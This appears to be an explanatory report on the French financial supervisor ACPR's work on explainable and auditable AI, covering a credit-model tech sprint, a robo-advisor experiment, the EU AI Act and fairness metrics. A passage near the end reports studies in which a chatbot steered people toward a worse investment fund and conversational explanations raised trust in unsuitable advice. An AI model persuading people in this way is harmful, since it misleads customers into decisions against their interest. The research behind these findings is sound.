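Checking works less well for the valuables option. At first the insurer ticked it on every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. The others may have wanted the cover or not noticed the box. The insurer then decided to tick it only when the model predicted that the customer would want it. A customer can correct the number of rooms without knowing where the figure came from, but knowing why extra cover was suggested would help them decide whether they need it, so level 2 seems right for this option.

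Level 3 remained untested. The staff who monitor the system and check compliance would need explanations, above all of its errors, but the workshop did not explore how to provide them.

### Governing and auditing algorithms

The rest of the framework concerns the firm that uses the algorithm. Before building it, the firm should decide whether the AI will have a critical role. A model that picks names for a marketing campaign can fail without doing much damage, but the bank that uses a neural network for sanctions checks must be able to process every message by hand if the network stops working. Dupont and colleagues therefore recommended a fallback plan, such as returning to the old process during repairs.

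In 2020, Fliche, Yang and Dupont repeated the 2018 warnings about human checks and also recommended that people not determine or word the explanations of an algorithm's results. This would prevent a loan officer from inventing a plausible reason for a refusal. But they also wanted staff to remain independent enough to overrule the algorithm, and staff can only do that if the automatic explanation is good enough for them to challenge.

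Validation should involve everyone affected, from the technical teams to the firm's risk committee. It should continue once the model is in use, because a learning model can become invalid when its data changes, whereas a rule-based system needs a new review mainly when someone changes its rules. The authors thought the existing policies on reporting significant changes to banks' internal capital models could apply to machine learning as they stood.

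A firm that outsources its AI should assess the risks beforehand, including whether it could bring the work back in-house. Its contract should give both the firm and the supervisor access to the code and the models. The authors warned against buying only a finished model, because the firm might then be unable to rebuild it.

Fliche, Yang and Dupont wanted auditors to examine an algorithm's code, data and documentation, and also to test it from outside, as a black box. For the outside tests, auditors could use explanatory methods, run the algorithm on their own test dataset (benchmarking), or build a "challenger" model and compare its predictions with those of the firm's model. If an algorithm allows only a level 1 or 2 explanation, the auditor should first check that this is acceptable given the risk.

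Challenger models would take a supervisor a lot of time and staff to build. The authors noted that a bank typically needs several years and dozens of people to develop a credit model, using only its own data. A supervisor would also have to adapt its tools to each firm's data format. The authors presented these methods as something the ACPR would have to work towards, with better tools, data and training.

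### What respondents disputed in 2020

The hub asked 23 questions about the paper and received 26 written replies, averaging 18 pages. It also held about ten telephone interviews. In his analysis, Dupont conceded that the hub should have said more clearly that it welcomed partial replies. He mostly reported objections without answering them, and stressed that the suggestions for supervisors were the market's views, not the ACPR's.

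Respondents generally accepted the idea of four levels, but many could not see where level 2 ended and level 3 began, since a justification may be a simplified approximation. They found level 1 of little use. They saw level 4 as closer to a software test than to an explanation, and some feared that it would lead to excessive demands, such as access to a supplier's code. Almost all wanted a worked example for each level. Dupont did not reply to these points.

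A few wanted higher levels in the table. A customer unhappy with a claims offer would want to know why it was so low, which requires level 2. For asset-freeze alerts, some thought the compliance analyst needed level 3, and one proposed level 4. Dupont did not answer, but the workshops produced evidence on both sides. The analyst at the sanctions bank can compare a name with a list without knowing why the model sent the alert. At the other bank, compliance experts did use explanations when deciding whether a transaction was suspicious. They could not use tables of technical scores, so the bank built them a graphical display. The right level may therefore depend on what the analyst has to decide as well as who the analyst is.

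The proposed audit tests met the strongest resistance. Several respondents accepted benchmarking for internal audits but objected to a supervisor using its own data. If that data was richer than the bank's, the test would not show whether the bank had made the best use of its own data. One respondent thought it unrealistic to expect an auditor with limited time to build a better model than one the firm had spent months on. Another asked whether the supervisor would have to explain its challenger model if that model flagged new suspicious transactions. Dupont did not answer these objections either, though the original paper had acknowledged the cost and the problem of data formats.

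Dupont did respond to two other criticisms. Respondents reported many uses of language processing, which the paper had not covered, and he said the ACPR would include them in future studies. He also agreed with those who wanted the explanations to be tested, because some explanation methods give radically different reasons for two almost identical cases.

Even a consistent explanation may mislead. One respondent warned that the most convincing explanations tell a story, sometimes at the expense of completeness or accuracy. The experiment Fliche cited in his 2023 article later gave some support to that concern.

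## From testing explanations to supervising AI under the EU AI Act

After the 2020 discussion paper, Fliche's hub began to test explanations in practice. In 2021 it invited data scientists to explain lenders' credit models, then worked with a doctoral student who tested explanations on the public.

### The 2021 tech sprint

A tech sprint is a short competition in which teams work on a problem set by a regulator. In its first tech sprint, in June and July 2021, the ACPR asked teams to explain how models predicted which consumers would default on a loan, without letting them see inside the models. Fliche said the ACPR held the sprint because it was important to involve the whole sector in issues that would be key to the future of financial services (ACPR, 2021). He added that twice as many people had applied as there were places. The ACPR also wanted to contribute to future regulation. The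 European Commission had proposed the AI Act that April, and credit scoring was then the only financial use on its high-risk list.

Four lenders (BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Crédit) spent about six months building nine models with the hub and trained them on real data. The ACPR then packaged the models as four "black boxes", which Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, described:

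| Black box | Input variables | Models inside |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Boosted trees, a neural network, and a combination of boosted trees with a random forest |
| B | 63 | A regulatory model made of several logistic regressions, and two random forests |
| C | 322 | A random forest |
| D | 8 | Boosted trees, and a combination of three such models |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors of the last. Logistic regression, a much older method, gives each variable a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The teams could submit a customer's details and receive a probability of default. For box D, they received the probability that the customer would appear in a Banque de France credit-risk register. The banks also gave the teams anonymised test data.

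Twelve teams of professionals took part in the first session, and a student session followed a week later. Each team had a day to work on the models and then five minutes to present its explanations to a jury of ACPR and Banque de France executives. One team acted out its explanations. The jury considered technical quality, originality, presentation and usefulness to regulators and businesses, but not the accuracy of the models. Quantmetry-Stellantis, Zelros and BourbakIA won the professional session.

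The most popular method was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables. It might attribute three percentage points of a borrower's default risk to the length of the loan. Many teams also trained a simpler model to imitate the black box. The teams could give reasons for a prediction with these methods, but they found it extremely difficult to identify the type of model. How hard a model was to explain depended more on the number of variables than on its type, and a random forest could be as hard to explain as a more complicated combination of models.

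The two random forests in box B differed only in their training data. One had learned from a sample with too many defaults by people who had no earlier banking incidents, so it gave such incidents less weight. The teams did not identify the cause, but they had only two days. A lender could have the same flaw in its data without knowing it, and a supervisor who could only query the model might miss it too. An inspector with the access that the 2020 paper recommended could examine the data directly.

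The teams also disagreed about what to tell customers. Some emphasised factors a borrower can change, such as the size of the loan. Others pointed out that this could hide a refusal based partly on age, which the customer ought to know about. The jury could judge whether an explanation looked clear, but no customers took part, so the sprint did not show how they would react.

### The robo-advisor experiment

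Astrid Bertrand, a doctoral student at the engineering school Télécom Paris, worked with the hub to study customers' reactions. She focused on robo-advisors, online tools that recommend investments automatically, and in particular those selling *assurance-vie*, a life insurance contract that also serves as a tax-efficient savings plan. French law requires the seller to explain why the contract suits the customer.

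Bertrand and colleagues built a simplified robo-advisor called Robex, which asked people about their finances and goals and recommended one of five fictional contracts. According to the ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023), they based it on interviews with the authority's life insurance inspectors and refined it with six consumer protection experts and five novice users.

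They then recruited 256 people, most of them new to finance, through an online platform that paid participants. One version of Robex gave suitable advice, and another recommended contracts that were too risky or too cautious for the person. Each version came in four formats, making eight groups of 32:

- no explanation;
- a chart linking the person's answers to the recommended level of risk;
- a similar chart in which people could change some answers and see the effect;
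- the same information in sentences, laid out like a text-message conversation.

According to Bertrand (2023) in *Quel degré de contrôle*, participants said whether the proposal seemed right for them and answered factual questions about it, such as how risky it was on a scale of 1 to 5. They also rated statements about trust, including whether Robex acted in their best interest.

The explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of the proposal, or their ability to accept good advice and reject bad. The conversational format increased their trust in unsuitable proposals, a result that Fliche cited in his 2023 article. Participants with less education understood the unsuitable proposals less well but were more inclined to accept them. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) concluded in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* that explanations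 based on customers' characteristics worked no better than none.

One possible reason is that an explanation can accurately describe why a tool gave bad advice. Robex might recommend a risky contract because someone wanted their savings to grow, and a novice reading that explanation may not realise that needing the money next year should have counted for more. As for the conversational format, Bertrand suggested that people found it familiar or treated the tool as if it were human.

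The experiment gives stronger evidence that explanations can mislead than that they never help. By a standard calculation, with 32 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. That is a large difference, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in understanding. Bertrand also marked differences with p-values of up to 0.07, a slightly looser cutoff than the usual 0.05, so the weaker results need repeating. Another limitation is that the participants were not investing their own money.

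*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a much larger trial with real customers. The trial randomly assigned 4,645 savings contracts at a leading French robo-advisor to a screen with or without an explanatory chart. Customers accepted the recommended risk level at about the same rate in both groups. The chart showed the typical customer with the same score, rather than how the individual's own answers had counted. The trial did not include deliberately bad advice or a conversational format, so it cannot confirm the more worrying result.

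Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, came closer to doing so. In their online experiment, people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot increased the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and reduced it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence. Fliche had warned in 2018 that firms might use AI to steer customers into bad deals.

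A firm can therefore comply with a duty to explain while selling people unsuitable products. The duty is still useful because, as Bertrand noted, it leaves a written record for supervisors. But supervisors also need to check the advice itself, perhaps by entering invented customer profiles into the tool and asking an expert whether the recommendations suit those customers.

Explanations might also mislead professionals. Winston Maxwell, the law professor who supervised Bertrand's thesis, said in Carnot TSN's *XAI-4-AML Chair* (2025) that people reviewing money-laundering alerts could become less vigilant if a model gave them too many explanations. That is plausible, but the experiment tested novices choosing a savings product, and compliance analysts may be harder to persuade.

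### Seminars and the ACPR's own AI tools

Bertrand presented the experiment on 6 March 2023 in *Les Lundis de l'IA et de la finance*, a seminar series that the ACPR ran with Télécom Paris. The first four seminars, from November 2020 to May 2021, covered explainability, fairness, data sharing, and regulation in Asia and Europe. Each drew 150 to 300 people, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence for anti-money laundering*, a project summary from the ANR, the French research funding agency.

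Fliche opened the March 2023 seminar with David Bounie, an economist at Télécom Paris. According to Télécom Paris, they asked what human control of algorithms is for, where it belongs and how people could become more independent of the machine. Thomas Baudel of IBM cited findings that human intervention made results worse once an algorithm's performance exceeded 80%, while an algorithm below 70% was not worth using. Maxwell recommended testing the person and the machine as a team to see whether a human check improved decisions.

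The ACPR also uses AI in its own work. Its LUCIA tool analyses large volumes of bank transactions so that inspectors can assess how well a bank's anti-money laundering models perform. Other tools translate technical documents, transcribe telephone calls and analyse advertisements, as Beau (2025), first deputy governor of the Banque de France and the ACPR's designated chair, explained in *Mettre en œuvre une surveillance efficace de l’IA dans le secteur financier*.

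In February 2024, outside data scientists and ACPR staff built eight prototypes using generative AI in three days. The ACPR chose four for further work and concluded that human inspectors should always do part of the analysis. It also expected that using AI would help it supervise AI, since staff learn the technology best by working with it.

### What the AI Act covers in finance

At the ACPR's industry meeting of 1 July 2026, three members of DIDRIT's technological risks team, Jade Al Yahya, Cyril Chhun and Julien Uri, explained how far the Act's high-risk categories for credit and insurance extend. The boundaries they described come from the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were still out for consultation:

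| Area | High-risk | Not in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing whether an individual is creditworthy | Systems used only to set the interest rate, systems mainly for detecting fraud, and internal models used only for prudential purposes |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing risk or setting prices, including decisions on exclusions and deductibles | Life insurance sold as an investment |

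Insurance that repays a loan if the borrower dies counts as life insurance here, as do personal pensions and long-term care cover. A robo-advisor like Robex would probably not be classed as high-risk, because it recommends life insurance as an investment. The home insurance model from the hub's 2019 workshops would probably not be high-risk either. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and is not limited to high-risk systems.

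The high-risk requirements were originally due on that date too. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The technical standards meant to help firms comply were still unfinished in July. In his speech of 9 September 2026, Beau confirmed that supervision would begin in December 2027.

The ACPR's role was less certain, because at the time of the July meeting Parliament still had to approve the bill. The ACPR assumed at that meeting that it would become the market surveillance authority for these financial uses. In September, Beau said that the ACPR would have the task but did not mention the bill, so his speech shows what the ACPR expected, not whether Parliament had voted.

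It was also unclear whether linear and logistic regression count as AI. Al Yahya and colleagues called the Act's seven-part definition hard to apply and the Commission's February 2025 guidance ambiguous. The EU's banking and insurance authorities and the European Central Bank had asked for changes, but the May agreement did not include them, and the institutions were trying again through the consultation on high-risk systems.

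The answer matters to lenders because logistic regression is a traditional way of scoring borrowers. Two reasons to leave it out are that its weights are easy to inspect and that supervisors already have rules for validating such models. But an applicant refused a loan suffers the same harm whatever the method. Simple models can also be unfair. The ACPR's own example of a model that almost reconstructs gender from other variables used logistic regression.

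### How the ACPR plans to supervise AI

Much of the AI in French finance falls outside the Act's two high-risk categories. At the July meeting, the ACPR said the areas the Act treats as high-risk were not those where firms used AI most. Almost all the banks and insurers in the ACPR's 2025 survey used AI, according to Beau. The survey covered only 44 institutions and counted any working application, so it does not show how much they rely on AI.

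For the rest, the ACPR intends to use existing financial law. Rules on risk management, customer protection and money laundering apply whether or not a firm uses AI, including in business lending, fraud detection, and home and motor insurance. Beau acknowledged in 2025 that supervisors still did little to monitor AI in practice. European authorities had found that the Act and the financial rules impose similar requirements, so the ACPR wants one approach for both, with more attention to riskier systems.

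The ACPR still has to develop an audit method. In May 2025 Maxwell said that it could not yet define its requirements for AI precisely, because the subject was new. By July 2026 the ACPR had chosen four priorities: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. It planned to seek help from other supervisors, state technical agencies and research institutes such as Inria.

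The fairness work was the furthest advanced. After workshops with volunteer firms in 2025, the ACPR published a discussion paper on 1 July 2026 and opened a consultation until 30 September, with a summary of the replies due by the end of the year. In the paper, the ACPR distinguished a disparity, meaning any systematic difference between groups, from a bias, meaning a departure from some relevant standard. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable in its context. For a supervisor, the standard is the law, but a firm may set itself a stricter one.

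The paper described three ways to measure fairness between groups. In lending, independence means approving the same proportion of each group. Separation means making errors at the same rates in each group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Sufficiency means that the same proportion of approved borrowers repay in each group.

A lender usually cannot satisfy all three. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 50 of 100 in group B, and that a model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not:

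| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 95% | 82% |

The model meets the separation test because its error rates are the same in both groups, but it fails the other two tests. To approve equal numbers, the lender would have to turn away more good borrowers from group A or accept more bad ones from group B. To make approvals equally reliable, the lender could be stricter with group B, but it would then refuse more of that group's good borrowers.

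The ACPR advised firms to consider the law, their data and which errors would do the most harm when choosing a measure. It did not set a single measure or threshold for every case. This flexibility makes sense, because wrongly refusing a loan and granting one that a person cannot repay are different harms. But it could also let a firm pick the measure on which its model looks best. An auditor would need to know why the firm chose its measure and, preferably, see evidence that it chose before seeing the results.

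Existing customer protection rules add another difficulty because they mostly limit when firms can sell or lend, while the ACPR sees the AI Act as more about giving people access. A lender that refuses applicants who might not repay may protect some of them from debt but exclude others who would have repaid.

The ACPR planned a similar paper on explainability for late 2026 or early 2027. It invited firms to workshops on systems they already use and said it would consider both how they produce explanations and how people receive them. It also told firms that explanations can mislead. The Robex experiment suggests a way to test for that, which is to give people some wrong recommendations and see whether the explanations help them notice.
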